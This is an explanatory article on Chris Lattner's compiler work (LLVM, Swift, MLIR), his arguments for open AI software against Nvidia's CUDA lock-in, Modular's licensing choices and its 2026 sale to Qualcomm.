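# Chris Lattner on open AI models and open AI infrastructure

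## Lattner's work before Modular, and what "open" means in AI

Chris Lattner is a software engineer who created LLVM, a set of compiler tools used across most of the computer industry, and Swift, the language behind most modern iPhone apps. In 2022 he co-founded Modular, a company that makes software for running AI models on many kinds of chip. The chip company Qualcomm bought Modular in July 2026, and Lattner is now an executive there. He argues that AI needs more open software, so that more people can build with it and no single supplier controls it.

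In AI, "open" can describe either the software that makes a model run on a chip or a model that its developer lets outsiders download. The debate about whether openness is safe is mostly about the models. Lattner has spent his career on the software, and most of his public statements are about it. His early work explains why he cares so much about it.

### How LLVM works

Lattner began LLVM in 2000 as a graduate student at the University of Illinois, where Vikram Adve advised him. A compiler translates code written by people into instructions for a particular chip. *LLVM*, Lattner's 2011 book chapter on the project's design, divides a typical compiler into three parts. The front end reads the source code and checks it for errors, the optimizer rewrites the program to run faster, and the back end produces the instructions for the chip.

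Clang, LLVM's front end for C and related languages, turns a line of C code that adds two numbers into an "add" instruction in LLVM's intermediate representation (IR). The IR is a simple language that isn't tied to any one programming language or chip. The optimizer then goes over the IR in a series of passes, each making one kind of improvement. For example, it can replace X − X with 0, or (X × 2) − X with X. Finally, the back end chooses the instructions for a particular processor, such as an Intel or Arm chip.

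Sharing the IR and optimizer saves work. Suppose programmers want to use 5 languages on 6 kinds of chip. If every pairing needs its own translator, that takes 5 × 6 = 30 translators. With a shared IR and optimizer, it takes 5 front ends and 6 back ends, or 11 parts plus the shared core. Supporting all five languages on a seventh chip then requires one new back end instead of five new translators. Any improvement to the optimizer also helps every combination.

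This count leaves out the effort each part takes, and a good back end is still a lot of work. The shared middle also has to suit every language and chip that relies on it, which became a problem for LLVM when AI arrived.

Earlier compilers had used this design, and GCC, the standard open-source compiler of the time, already supported many languages and chips. But GCC's parts were so entangled that outsiders could hardly reuse them. Its back end used the front end's data to produce debugging information, so anyone writing a new front end had to understand much of the rest of the compiler. LLVM's developers built it as a collection of separate libraries, with the IR as the only way into the optimizer, so someone adding a language needed to learn little besides the IR. Both projects published their source code, but LLVM's was easier for outsiders to build on.

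### Why rivals paid for the same compiler

Apple hired Lattner in 2005, when LLVM was still a research project. *Lessons from LLVM* (Russell, 2021) reports a 2021 conference interview in which he told the story. An Apple vice-president frustrated with GCC gave him about a year to show that LLVM was useful. If it failed, he could work on GCC. An experienced colleague told him he was wasting his time, because nothing would ever replace GCC.

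LLVM's first success at Apple was in graphics. Apple was moving its computers from PowerPC to Intel chips, and the graphics team was struggling with its hand-written compilers. LLVM helped the team support the new hardware. Other uses followed one at a time, and Apple dropped GCC altogether with version 5 of Xcode, its toolkit for app developers. CAPSL's *Contemporary Compilers* (2012), a set of university lecture slides, lists LLVM's less restrictive licence among Apple's reasons for taking an interest. LLVM's licence allows a company to build the code into a closed product, while GCC's requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code on the same terms.

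Swift compiles through LLVM, so Lattner could use an existing optimizer and back ends rather than build new ones. He started work on the language in July 2010 and built much of its basic structure in secret, according to *Chris Lattner's Homepage*. Apple launched Swift in 2014 and made it open source in December 2015.

By then Google, Intel, AMD and Nvidia were contributing to LLVM alongside Apple, though several of them compete fiercely. Lattner said in a 2019 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Chris Lattner*, that the companies do it out of commercial interest. Each needs an excellent compiler, but building one alone costs so much, and takes such rare skills, that even the largest would rather not. Google put its effort into Clang because so much of its own code is in C++. Nvidia used Clang and LLVM in CUDA, its proprietary software for programming its chips.

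In his 2011 chapter, Lattner also argues that a compiler serving more languages and chips attracts more users, some of whom become contributors and improve it in turn. He contrasts this with proprietary compilers, whose quality depends on their owners' budgets. He does not claim that open compilers are always better, and his own example of a proprietary compiler, Intel's, was well known for producing fast code.

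Community norms, as well as money, kept the rivals working together. Russell reports that contributors were expected to leave their "corporate hats" outside and argue as engineers. A company's release deadline did not justify accepting its code. The community occasionally expelled people who would not collaborate, including some prolific contributors.

Most of this account comes from Lattner himself, but LLVM is undoubtedly widely used. According to *The LLVM Compiler Infrastructure* (2025), a page from the Coordinated Science Laboratory at the university where the project began, virtually all software on Apple's devices depends on it, as do Nvidia's graphics chips and many Android phones. The achievement had limits, because most of these companies shared the cost of the compiler and made their money elsewhere. Nvidia, for example, could help pay for LLVM and still keep CUDA closed.

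### Google's AI chips and MLIR

Lattner joined Google in August 2017 after about five months running the software team for Tesla's Autopilot. He says in his online résumé, *Chris Lattner*, that he led the infrastructure team for TensorFlow, Google's open-source library for building AI models. He also led the effort to get TensorFlow working on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and to offer the chips to cloud customers.

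At Google he ran into the problem of 30 translators again. TensorFlow had grown to include "seven or eight" different intermediate representations, he said in the 2021 interview that Russell wrote up, and the teams behind them did not realise they were working on the same problem. Some code targeted clusters of more than a thousand machines and some targeted phones, and the two kinds had almost nothing in common. As a result, users got poor error messages and unpredictable speed, and had trouble supporting new chips.

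LLVM could not fix this because its IR is too low-level. Lattner describes it as roughly C with vectors added. An AI model consists largely of operations on big grids of numbers, such as multiplying matrices. LLVM's IR represents a matrix multiplication as loops of small additions and multiplications. A compiler cannot easily recognize the matrix multiplication in those loops, which it needs to do to use any special circuits the chip has for that operation.

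Lattner (2025) recalls in *What about the MLIR compiler infrastructure?* that he and four colleagues sketched an alternative on a whiteboard in 2018. They called it MLIR, for "multi-level intermediate representation". LLVM has one fixed IR, while MLIR lets developers create many, called dialects, each with the operations and data types that suit one purpose. *Pudding* (2026), which presents a compiler for memory chips that can also compute, sorts the common dialects by what they describe: a field such as linear algebra, a program structure such as loops, or a type of hardware such as GPUs.

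A compiler built with MLIR moves a program through these dialects in small steps. A matrix multiplication might start as a single operation in the linear algebra dialect. The compiler can first make any changes that depend on knowing it is a matrix multiplication, then break it into loops, and then turn the loops into GPU instructions. Different parts of a program can be at different levels at the same time. LLVM or a similar tool still handles the final steps, such as deciding which values to keep in the chip's registers.

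The reasoning behind MLIR was the same as for LLVM, applied one level higher. Lattner, Amini and colleagues (2020) explain in *MLIR* that the team lacked the resources to build a separate improved compiler for every use. Much of a compiler is the same whether it handles phone apps or AI models. It needs testing tools, error reporting and a way to run passes, and MLIR provides those parts once. Lattner and his colleagues also acknowledge that if everyone can define a dialect, people may define incompatible ones, and they doubted that technology alone could prevent this.

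Google gave MLIR to the LLVM Foundation, a nonprofit, in September 2019. Lattner and Davis (2019) announced the gift in *MLIR* and listed 14 partner companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. They said the partners made more than 95% of the world's data-centre accelerator hardware. By 2025 several major AI compilers used MLIR, as did parts of CUDA. MLIR had become a standard toolkit but had not broken Nvidia's dominance, and disputes over its governance had followed.

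Lattner left Google in January 2020 for SiFive, a processor design company, where he ran engineering and applied MLIR to chip design. Two years later he founded Modular with Tim Davis, the Google product manager who had co-written the MLIR announcement. According to his résumé, they believed at the start that running models would become more important than training them, and that the world would need many kinds of AI chips.

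### The layers of an AI system

Modular works in the middle of a stack of technologies. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the application sends the text to serving software. This software loads the model into the chips' memory, collects requests from many users and returns the answers. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which its developer set through training. The system produces each piece of an answer by running the text through a long series of calculations with those weights.

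Small programs called kernels carry out the calculations. Each kernel performs one operation, such as matrix multiplication, and engineers tune it for one type of chip. A compiler translates the kernels and the model's overall plan of operations into instructions for the chip. Modular draws a simpler version of this stack, with the model at the top, the hardware at the bottom and two of its products in between: MAX, for building and serving models, and Mojo, a programming language.

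The multiplication problem is now worst for kernels. Lattner (2025), in *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 6*, points out that PyTorch, a popular library for building models, has thousands of distinct operations. To support, say, 2,000 operations on 6 types of chip, engineers would have to write 12,000 kernels by hand. Nvidia's customers can avoid much of this work because Nvidia supplies a library of tuned kernels for its own chips. Lattner sees that library as one source of lock-in, where customers stay with a supplier because leaving would cost too much.

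### Open source, source-available and open-weight

Each layer of the stack can be open or closed independently of the others, and different terms apply to software and to models.

Software is open source if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code for any purpose. The LLVM project uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which meets this standard. Software is source-available if the public can read the code but the licence has restrictions that an open-source licence could not include. A typical restriction forbids competitors from selling the software as a service.

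A model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and alter its weights. Developers often release the weights without the training data or the training code. People who download such a model can adapt it through further training, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. Open-source code, by contrast, contains everything a programmer needs to rebuild the program. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service.

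The table below combines the two questions. It uses vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, as an example of open software.

| | Open software | Closed software |
|---|---|---|
| **Open weights** | Google's Gemma models, served with vLLM on AMD chips. The user still depends on AMD for hardware and on Google for new versions. | DeepSeek's models, running on Nvidia chips through CUDA. The user still depends on Nvidia for both the chips and the software. |
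| **Closed weights** | A bank's private model, which the bank serves with vLLM. Its customers still depend on the bank for any access to the model. | OpenAI's flagship GPT models, through OpenAI's own service. The user depends on OpenAI for access, price and how long each version stays available. |

Real systems are messier than this. CUDA counts as closed, for example, even though it contains code from LLVM and MLIR.

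An open-weight model can still be tied to one company's chips, as the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's work shows. Lattner (2025), in *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 2*, discusses the news that DeepSeek had achieved its breakthrough by "bypassing" CUDA and programming at a lower level, called PTX. But PTX also belongs to Nvidia, so code written for it is no easier to move to another company's chips. The model's weights don't require an Nvidia chip, but running them quickly on a different chip takes kernels and serving software that suit it. Until someone writes that software, people who are free to download the model may have no practical way to run it except on Nvidia's chips.

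Open software does not make a closed model open either. The Apache licence covers the tool and places no conditions on what people make with it, so a company can train and serve a model entirely with open-source software and never release the weights. Apple has similarly used LLVM to build proprietary operating systems. LLVM, Clang, Swift and MLIR all belong to the software layers, so Lattner's record up to 2022 is one of opening infrastructure and does not show what he thinks about releasing weights.

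## The argument of 2025 and 2026: open tools let more people build AI

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek shook the AI industry with an open-weight model that appeared to need far less computing power than its American rivals, and Nvidia's share price fell. On 30 January Lattner published his interpretation of the event in the first post of a series called "Democratizing AI Compute", which reached its eleventh part that June. The series and two later interviews contain most of his case for open tools.

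### What Lattner took from DeepSeek

In *DeepSeek's Impact on AI*, Lattner (2025) took DeepSeek's success as evidence against leading AI companies' long-standing claim that cutting-edge research requires billions of dollars' worth of computing. He argued that new ideas and better use of the hardware had reduced the need for expensive GPUs, so a small, focused team could challenge a much larger company. He credited engineering and did not mention that anyone could download the model's weights.

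He also expected demand for AI to surge as it got cheaper. If developers could use only a few of the available chips well, shortages would limit who benefited, so he wanted software that made more kinds of chips practical to use.

Lattner came closer to praising DeepSeek's openness in *The Shape of Compute*, a June 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast. He listed the company's advances, including a new form of attention (the operation a model uses to relate each part of a text to the others) and training with less precise numbers, which saves computing power. He thanked DeepSeek for publishing this work when it didn't have to, and guessed that doing so had moved AI forward by about six months. But the benefit he described was that other engineers could learn the methods. A company can publish its methods and keep its weights private, so his thanks are not an argument for open weights.

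Lattner also guessed in the same interview, without inside knowledge, that DeepSeek had hundreds of people working on the problem rather than five. He added that the leading teams routinely program Nvidia's chips in PTX, the level below CUDA, and that most people hadn't known this. On this account, DeepSeek shows what a large group of experts can do with the existing tools. A group without such experts could not have copied it, and Lattner blames the tools for how few experts there are.

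### How CUDA won, and what it costs developers

Nvidia made CUDA run on the gaming GPUs that many people already owned, and kept its chips compatible from one generation to the next. Lattner (2025), in *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 3*, sees this as the foundation of CUDA's success. A programmer could learn CUDA on a cheap desktop PC and later move to expensive data-centre hardware. CUDA became more useful to new developers as people wrote more software for it.

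In 2012 researchers used two Nvidia gaming GPUs to train AlexNet, the deep learning model that started the modern AI boom. When Google released TensorFlow in 2015 and Meta released PyTorch in 2016, Nvidia took on the work of making both libraries fast on its chips. Lattner says Google and Meta let Nvidia do this because their best engineers had other priorities.

Most AI researchers use Nvidia's chips, so they invent methods that suit those chips. Nvidia then designs its libraries and next chips around the new methods, which gives researchers another reason to keep using them. FlashAttention-3, a widely used technique for speeding up attention, worked only on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs.

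CUDA did all this while remaining proprietary, so Lattner cannot argue that closed platforms fail. He attributes its success to long investment, good execution and some luck. He complains that CUDA has become hard to use and to switch away from.

Lattner (2025) acknowledges in *CUDA is the incumbent, but is it any good?* that how much this matters depends on the developer. People who build applications on AI libraries benefit from CUDA because nearly all of those libraries work well on Nvidia's chips. Their main problem is that mismatched versions of CUDA, the drivers and the libraries can break their systems.

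Engineers who write kernels have a harder time. CUDA dates from before the deep learning boom and requires C++, while AI developers mostly use Python. Most of the arithmetic in a modern model runs on Tensor Cores, circuits that specialise in matrix multiplication. Getting full speed out of them can take trial and error, reverse engineering or a descent into PTX, which Nvidia only partly documents.

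Even developers who stay with Nvidia have to keep rewriting their code. Lattner explains in the second part of the series that old CUDA kernels usually run on a new generation of chips, but often far below the speed the chips can reach. Some PTX instructions for Hopper don't work on Blackwell, the next generation. Supporting another company's chips means maintaining a second version of the code, which only large organisations have the resources to do. By Lattner's figure, Nvidia had about 98% of the data-centre GPU market in 2023, so most developers write for Nvidia first.

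### Why open alternatives did not displace CUDA

In 2008, Lattner was a lead engineer on one of the alternatives, OpenCL, Apple's system for programming chips from many manufacturers. Apple then gave it to an industry standards body, the Khronos Group. Lattner tells the story in Modular's *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 5*, published in March 2025. The committee made decisions slowly, and its member companies were competitors, so they hid new chip features from each other until the chips had shipped. Apple had donated a written specification without a complete working version, so each company wrote its own, and the versions diverged.

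OpenCL spread widely on phones but never gained a standard way to use Tensor Cores. Lattner estimates that this often makes it 5 to 10 times slower than CUDA. Apple itself abandoned OpenCL for its own system, Metal.

The next attempts were compilers that generate kernels automatically. One of their most important techniques is kernel fusion. Suppose a model multiplies two matrices and then changes every negative number in the result to zero. With two separate kernels, the first writes the whole result to memory and the second reads it back. A compiler can merge them, so the chip zeroes each negative number as soon as it calculates it. Lattner (2025) says in *What about TVM, XLA, and AI compilers?* that this sometimes doubles the speed. Models combine hundreds of operations in different ways, so nobody could write all the merged kernels by hand.

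TVM, which began at the University of Washington, was an open-source compiler of this kind. Unlike OpenCL, it came as working code, and many chip companies adopted it. But they made incompatible changes to their own copies and complained when improvements to the shared version broke those copies.

Google's compiler, XLA, has a closed version for Google's TPU chips and a public version. Google puts most of its effort into the closed one. The public version typically calls Nvidia's own libraries to run fast on Nvidia's GPUs. Lattner worked on XLA at Google, and says the team never made a change to help other chips that put TPU performance at risk.

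Generative AI then made both compilers less useful. Their designers had built them around a fixed set of fairly simple operations and hidden the chip's details to make programming easier. The new models needed complicated custom kernels that depended on those details.

Lattner's company competes with these projects, so he is not a neutral judge of them. But Warden (2021) described the same pattern before ChatGPT, in *Why are ML Compilers so Hard?* Drawing on ten years of work on running models across different platforms, he wrote that AI compilers, including TVM and XLA, had done well in particular areas but were still not how most users ran their models. Generative AI therefore can't fully explain the pattern.

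MLIR, Lattner's own project, had similar trouble. Competing companies willingly shared the basic toolkit, but they tried to develop its AI-specific parts in different ways. Lattner learned that the employers who paid contributors' salaries had more influence over them than he did. He concluded that a small team should define a project before a large community joins it.

OpenCL, TVM and MLIR were all open, and none of them displaced CUDA. In *Why do HW companies struggle to build AI software?*, Lattner (2025) acknowledges that "being open only helps if you also keep up," referring to oneAPI, Intel's open alternative to CUDA. He thinks chip companies fall behind because they treat software as an overhead on the chip and their biggest customers keep pulling engineers away to solve one-off problems.

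Lattner thinks a successful rival to CUDA needs an open community, but also one working implementation, strong leadership and top speed on Nvidia's own hardware. By June 2025 he was presenting Modular as that rival. Lattner (2025), in *How is Modular Democratizing AI Compute?*, gives the company a tick on all 11 criteria, though an outside reviewer might well have been less generous. His one warning is that Modular still had to prove its software on chips more specialised than CPUs and GPUs.

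### Who gets to build AI

Lattner made the wider argument in April 2026, in an interview for Refactoring Podcast's *Every Engineer Is a Manager Now* (2026). He said computer science students have been learning AI for years, yet most companies build on a service such as OpenAI's because they can't do the work themselves. Few people can program GPUs well, and they have little reason to want easier tools. As a result, a few excellent teams build the leading models and everyone else follows them. He wants a research group of five people to be able to take part.

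This belief comes from his time at Google. He told Latent Space that an engineer there who got stuck could walk down the hallway and ask whoever had written the relevant software to fix it. Engineers at a startup can't do that. He said he was talking about the gap in talent and leaving aside the gap in computing power.

His main analogy is Swift. Before Swift, people wrote iPhone apps in Objective-C, which some experts saw no need to replace. It was powerful but decades old and difficult to learn. Swift "massively multiplied" the number of people who could build apps, Lattner told Refactoring Podcast, and he thinks GPU programming could grow in the same way. He estimates that 10 to 100 times as many people should be doing it.

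The analogy is plausible, but he offers no figures for how much of the growth in app development Swift caused. Apple also controlled the iPhone and the App Store, so it could make Swift a standard way to reach its customers. Modular has to persuade developers to use Mojo on chips that other companies design, and Nvidia has good reason to keep them on CUDA.

A one-day hackathon in 2025 offers some direct evidence that Mojo is easy to pick up. Modular invited about 100 people. Lattner told Latent Space that the winning team of four had never used Mojo or programmed a GPU, but built a simple system for training a model, using software that Modular had designed only for running models. They had help from AI coding tools. A hackathon demo is far from a working product, but this one suggests that beginners can get started quickly.

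AI tools also make it easier to leave CUDA. According to Lattner, a developer can ask Anthropic's Claude to translate a CUDA kernel into Mojo, then check that the new kernel gives the same results. But if AI can rewrite kernels for any chip, developers may not need Modular's new language. Lattner answers that people will still want to read the code to see whether a change will make a product too slow or too expensive. That is a reason to prefer readable code, but it helps Mojo less if developers come to rely on tests instead of reading kernels.

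Lattner has fairly modest hopes for what these new programmers will build. He told the Refactoring Podcast that AI should become "just another programming paradigm", as object-oriented programming did. Programmers would use models for suitable jobs, such as interpreting speech or sensor readings, and ordinary code for the rest. His example is a watch app whose small model combines the watch's readings with data from a bike tracker. He finds that more exciting than another chatbot, and sees no sense in replacing all software with one giant model.

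### More code for the same reviewers

If open tools bring in more programmers, someone has to review what they contribute. Lattner, who is on the board of the LLVM Foundation, told Refactoring Podcast that he was "a little bit worried" about what AI would do to open source. A contributor can now produce a large change with little effort, but maintainers have far more changes to review, and each takes as much work as before.

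His deeper concern is about training new maintainers. Maintainers have traditionally spent time on newcomers' code because some newcomers would become maintainers. If low-quality AI-written code takes up that time, promising newcomers get less attention, and the project may later lack reviewers who understand it, the kind of expert shortage Lattner wants to end.

AI tools are also weakening the licences that open projects depend on. Someone can have a model rewrite a program in another language and then claim the original licence no longer applies. Lattner described a dispute in the LLVM community over someone who used AI agents to take apart a proprietary tool and copy its behaviour, in breach of its licence. He thinks copyright law will have to change.

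He still expects projects to find new ways of working, though he did not say what those would be. He also rejected the interviewer's suggestion that an explosion of open-source software would be good in itself. He said the world needs better software and new ideas more than it needs copies of what already exists.

### Has CUDA's hold loosened?

Lattner's plan depends on software that runs as well on other companies' chips as CUDA does on Nvidia's. In June 2025, Modular announced with AMD that AMD's MI325 chip running Modular's software roughly matched Nvidia's H200 running vLLM, the open-source serving program, on some popular open models. This is Modular's own comparison, as the hosts of Latent Space summarised it.

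The test compared two pairings of chip and software, so it can't separate the effect of Modular's software from that of AMD's hardware. It also left out Nvidia's own serving software, and Nvidia already had a newer generation of chips than the H200. Lattner said in the interview that Modular's serving software still lacked some of vLLM's features. Even so, rough parity is far better than the 5- to 10-fold penalty he describes for OpenCL. For the models tested, a customer could consider AMD without expecting to lose much speed.

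By the spring of 2026, CUDA still kept the industry tied to Nvidia, according to *Trying to break Nvidia's lock-in* (Heath, 2026). The journalist Alex Heath interviewed Lattner that March at Nvidia's annual conference, hours after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had celebrated CUDA's 20th anniversary and called it the company's "flywheel".

Developers who find CUDA too difficult can write kernels in Triton, a language based on Python. Lattner estimated in 2025 that Triton loses 15–20% of the performance available on Nvidia's GPUs, which many developers may accept in exchange for easier programming.

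### What tools cannot supply

In *Chris Lattner, Modular*, a profile by the investment firm DFJ Growth, Lattner says that the benefits of AI shouldn't depend on who can handle the "complexity and risk" of choosing hardware and infrastructure. That is a complaint about difficulty. Better tools make AI easier to build, but most of the expense would remain because training a leading model also takes enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of data.

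Better software could narrow the gap in computing power between large labs and small groups, but not close it. Suppose a leading lab has 100,000 GPUs and experts who get 80% of the possible speed out of them, while a small research group has 100 GPUs and gets only 20%. The lab then has 4,000 times as much usable computing power. If better tools bring the group up to 80% as well, the ratio falls to 1,000. The group can do four times as much as before, which might make a new project possible, but it still can't train a rival to the lab's best model.

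In Lattner's account, DeepSeek combined clever engineering with hundreds of staff. He told Latent Space in 2025 that Modular was working on inference, which nobody had made easy, rather than training, which PyTorch had already opened up to ordinary developers. He also said GPUs are hard to buy sensibly, because customers often have to commit to them for three years, while Nvidia may release something better within one.

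His argument is much stronger for people who start from a model that already exists. Modular's software supported about 500 models by mid-2025, and Lattner said many companies wanted to adapt models without handing their private data to a supplier. A group of five could realistically adapt a model this way, and good tools would help a lot. But someone with far more money would first have to train a capable model and release the weights.

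## What Modular opened, and its sale to Qualcomm

While Lattner was arguing for open tools, Modular kept the Mojo compiler and the core of MAX closed. It began opening the outer layers of its software in 2024, but published the compiler and the core only after Qualcomm had bought the company. Mojo is now open source, but parts of MAX are only source-available.

### From the standard library to the compiler

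In March 2024 Modular released the core of Mojo's standard library, the ready-made code for common tasks that comes with a language. Modular's *The Next Big Step in Mojo🔥 Open Source* (2024) promised more than "making source code available". The company also published the library's revision history and accepted changes from outsiders. It chose the Apache 2.0 licence with two exceptions from LLVM, which let people use the code without crediting Modular and combine it more easily with software such as the Linux kernel.

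Programmers still needed Modular's closed compiler to run any of this code. They could fix a function in the library but could not change how the language worked. *Mojo's standard library goes open source* (fnands.pages.dev, 2024) noted that some people on the forum Hacker News grumbled about this, but the post was sympathetic to Modular's developers.

In May 2025, Modular (2025) next opened the rest of the standard library, the MAX kernels and the code for serving models, bringing its total open code to more than 450,000 lines. The kernels mattered most because they are expensive to write. Outsiders could now study and adapt tuned kernels for Nvidia chips such as the A100 and H100. That November, Modular (2025) opened the whole Python interface to MAX.

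Modular open-sourced the Mojo compiler on 18 August 2026, a week after the language reached version 1.0. The compiler had been closed for about four years. Modular put it under the same Apache licence as the library, so anyone can now port Mojo to a new chip or start a competing version (*Mojo🔥 is now open source!*, 2026).

At first Modular would not accept outside changes to the compiler. Tsai's *Mojo 1.0* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that AI coding had made it more careful about contributions, and its hope to accept them by the end of the year. Linuxiac's *Mojo 1.1 Programming Language Opens Its Compiler to External Contributions* (2026) reports that Modular began accepting them in September and moved its internal list of compiler problems to a public site.

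### A licence that favoured Nvidia's chips

Modular had let people use its closed software for free, but the terms depended on whose chips they had. In April 2025 the company replaced its licence, which it admitted felt "restrictive and confusing". The new terms, set out in *A New, Simpler License for MAX and Mojo* (2025), let businesses use MAX and Mojo without limit on ordinary processors and Nvidia GPUs. They had to contact Modular to use more than eight of any other accelerator, including AMD's GPUs.

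The version that Modular (2026) published in March 2026 kept this limit for commercial use. It also banned reverse engineering and required a company to get Modular's permission to run its application on a chip it had designed itself.

These terms worked against Lattner's aim of loosening Nvidia's hold. A business could run MAX on 100 Nvidia GPUs for free, but needed a separate agreement to run it on 100 AMD GPUs. Modular probably set these terms because Nvidia's rivals and their customers had more reason to pay. Nvidia already had CUDA, while its rivals badly needed better software.

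Modular dropped the device limits in August 2026, three weeks after the sale to Qualcomm closed. Qualcomm makes its money from chips, so it can afford to give software away, much as the companies behind LLVM did. If that is why Modular dropped the limits, the sale made its software more open.

### What the MAX licence allows

On 22 October 2026 Modular published the remaining core of MAX. The release includes the graph compiler, which works out how to run a model's operations efficiently; the runtime, which manages the work as the model runs; and the code that supports particular chips. Many other parts of MAX, including the kernels, stay under Apache 2.0.

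The table gives the main terms for the newly published parts, from Modular's *MAX License*, last modified on 21 October 2026.

| What someone might want to do | Terms |
|---|---|
| Use MAX in a business, on any company's chips | Allowed, with no fee and no limit on the number of chips |
| Change the source code for internal use | Allowed |
| Sell a changed version | Allowed, but only as object code, the compiled form that machines run, and with a copy of the licence |
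| Publish the changed source code | Allowed only in a copy of Modular's repository made in order to contribute to a Modular project |
| Sell other companies access to MAX as a hosted service | Allowed, but the seller must display a Modular mark and get written approval for materials that carry it |
| Have an AI system use MAX's code to produce a substitute for MAX | Forbidden, even if the substitute copies none of the code |

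This is generous for a source-available licence, since many of them ban competing hosted services. The limit on publishing changed source is more serious. If a university group improves MAX's support for a new chip and Modular declines to include the work, the group can distribute the compiled program but, unlike with LLVM, cannot run its own public project with the source code.

The ban on AI-written substitutes addresses the use of AI to get around licences, which Lattner had discussed in April 2026. Users may still use AI tools to explain or improve MAX, or to write software that runs on it.

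Modular can change the terms for future releases, but people can keep using an earlier release under its original terms as long as they comply with those terms. This protects users from suddenly losing access, but it helps less in the long run because an old version of MAX won't support new chips and models.

Modular's marketing has described its software as more open than its licence allows. An undated product page calls "MAX+Mojo" open source and invites people to fork it, or start their own version from the code. Mojo and much of MAX are now open source, but MAX's core is not.

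### Modular's reasons for keeping control

Modular defends opening Mojo slowly by arguing that "small and tight-knit design teams (not committees)" design languages best. It adds that the team needs feedback from a wider community to avoid becoming an echo chamber. Lattner's experience with Swift and the OpenCL committee fits this view.

But a small team can publish its code without letting anyone else decide what goes into it. Modular did this in August 2026, when it released the compiler and accepted no outside changes for about a month. So the argument explains why Modular wanted to make the decisions, but not why it kept the code private. A better reason is that an open licence would have let a rival release its own version of Mojo while the language was still changing.

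Modular makes a different argument for MAX, which is meant to let developers program many kinds of chip in one way. *MAX is now source available and open to everyone* (2026) warns that this gets much harder if each platform has "its own incompatible version". The announcement links to Lattner's 2025 account of what went wrong with MLIR.

After Google gave MLIR away, engineers from across the industry added dialects for AI. Lattner says project leaders had little authority to reject contributions. The LLVM Foundation helped with legal matters and oversight but left the technical design to the community. Many of the early dialects suited TensorFlow but fit PyTorch and generative AI poorly.

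Most of MLIR's early developers, including Lattner, then left Google, and many went to chip companies. Former colleagues built competing private products on the shared dialects, and communication between their teams broke down. Lattner later gave MLIR's AI dialects two thumbs up for their open community and three thumbs down for fragmentation.

This history is a good argument for clear leadership but a weak one for a restrictive licence. The MLIR community responded by appointing a team to guide the project and separating the core from the AI dialects in its charter. Lattner welcomed these changes and did not call for a tighter licence. He also credits Google's open approach with much of MLIR's early success.

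The MAX licence doesn't stop companies from making incompatible versions. A chipmaker can alter MAX for its own chip and sell the result as object code, so nobody outside the company could read the changes or merge them back. TVM fragmented in a similar way. A licence like GCC's would address this more directly because it would require the chipmaker to share its changes, but many companies avoid such licences.

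The MAX licence prevents an independent public version that could draw developers away from Modular. That might help keep everyone on the same software. It also protects the owner's investment, and Modular says it designed the licence partly for MAX's "long-term sustainability".

Modular took the opposite approach with Mojo, even though incompatible versions of a language can also do a lot of damage. It calls Apache 2.0 "the gold standard for programming languages and compilers", but much of what it did not release under that licence in October is a compiler. The company says it expects its approach to keep evolving, so it may still open the rest of MAX.

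### The sale

Qualcomm announced on 24 June 2026 that it would buy Modular, paying entirely in its own shares. Rooprai (2026), in *Qualcomm to buy startup Modular for $4 billion in AI software push*, put the value at $3.92 billion. *Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion* (2026) reports that the price included $300 million for employees and that investors had valued Modular at $1.6 billion nine months earlier.

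The deal closed on 29 July. Modular (2026) announced that Lattner would become Qualcomm's executive vice president of advanced AI software and platforms, and that Mojo, MAX and the company's cloud service would continue under their own names. His co-founder, Tim Davis, took charge of Modular.

Modular once presented itself as an alternative to the largest technology companies. In an early post, it argued that the world could not wait for their "trickle-down AI software" and asked, "If not Big Tech, who will solve this for the world?"

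Lattner had also criticised chip companies' AI software in 2025. A year later he sold his company to one of them.

Lattner has publicly explained the sale by pointing to Qualcomm's scale. In the announcement by Qualcomm (2026), he said that Modular was founded on the belief that AI needs a more open software foundation, and that joining a larger company would speed up that work and help grow an open ecosystem that "broadens participation".

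The sale could still be consistent with Modular's original aim. Qualcomm is best known for phone chips and is trying to win business in data centres, so it gains if developers can easily leave Nvidia's CUDA. But it has much less reason to help them choose AMD.

### Can a chipmaker own neutral software?

Before the sale, Modular called its plan a "Switzerland" strategy. Krystal Hu reported for Reuters in September 2025 that the company wanted to be a neutral layer between chips and that it worked with both Nvidia and AMD. Lattner said at the time that the goal wasn't to crush Nvidia.

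Modular has promised that this will continue. On the day the deal closed, it told its users that the ecosystem would be "open to all hardware makers". Modular's *ModCon 2026* (2026), a summary of its August developer conference, commits the company to supporting and optimising for chips that compete directly with Qualcomm's. At Qualcomm's Snapdragon Summit in September, Lattner said that developers should be free to choose the best hardware for each use, as quoted by Ahn Se-jun (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24.

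None of these promises guarantees equal treatment. Qualcomm told investors that the purchase would bring "optimal day-zero performance" on its new chips. Modular could keep its word to AMD and still tune its software for Qualcomm first, leaving AMD's customers months behind. Google similarly put its own chips first when it developed XLA.

To have MAX ready when a new chip goes on sale, a rival chipmaker would also have to either share its unreleased design with a company Qualcomm owns or do the work itself. The October release makes doing the work itself more realistic. Modular says a few engineers at another company, HTEC, had already added support for Google's TPUs in a few months, with Modular only assisting.

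So far outsiders can read the code that supports Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips, but not the code for Dragonfly, Qualcomm's data-centre chip. Modular plans to release that and the code for Google's TPUs in the coming months. Support for both is new, so Modular may be waiting simply because the code isn't ready.

Two details of the MAX licence could also worry a rival chipmaker. The March 2026 terms let Modular use data about how people used its software for any purpose, and the October terms extend that right to Modular's "affiliates", which now include Qualcomm. The licence doesn't specify what data Modular collects. The licence's patent grant comes from Modular and covers MAX "as delivered", so a chipmaker's lawyers might ask whether it protects modified versions or extends to Qualcomm's own patents.

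Other chipmakers' early response has been friendly. AMD appeared on stage at the August conference, and ServeTheHome's *Qualcomm Modular Open-Sourced at ModCon 2026* (2026) called this "a big step" for a company that could have treated Qualcomm as a competitor. The head of d-Matrix, a chip startup, described its partnership with Modular as a natural fit. Appearing at a conference takes little commitment, though. Stronger evidence of support would be a rival assigning its own engineers to MAX or recommending MAX to customers over its own software.

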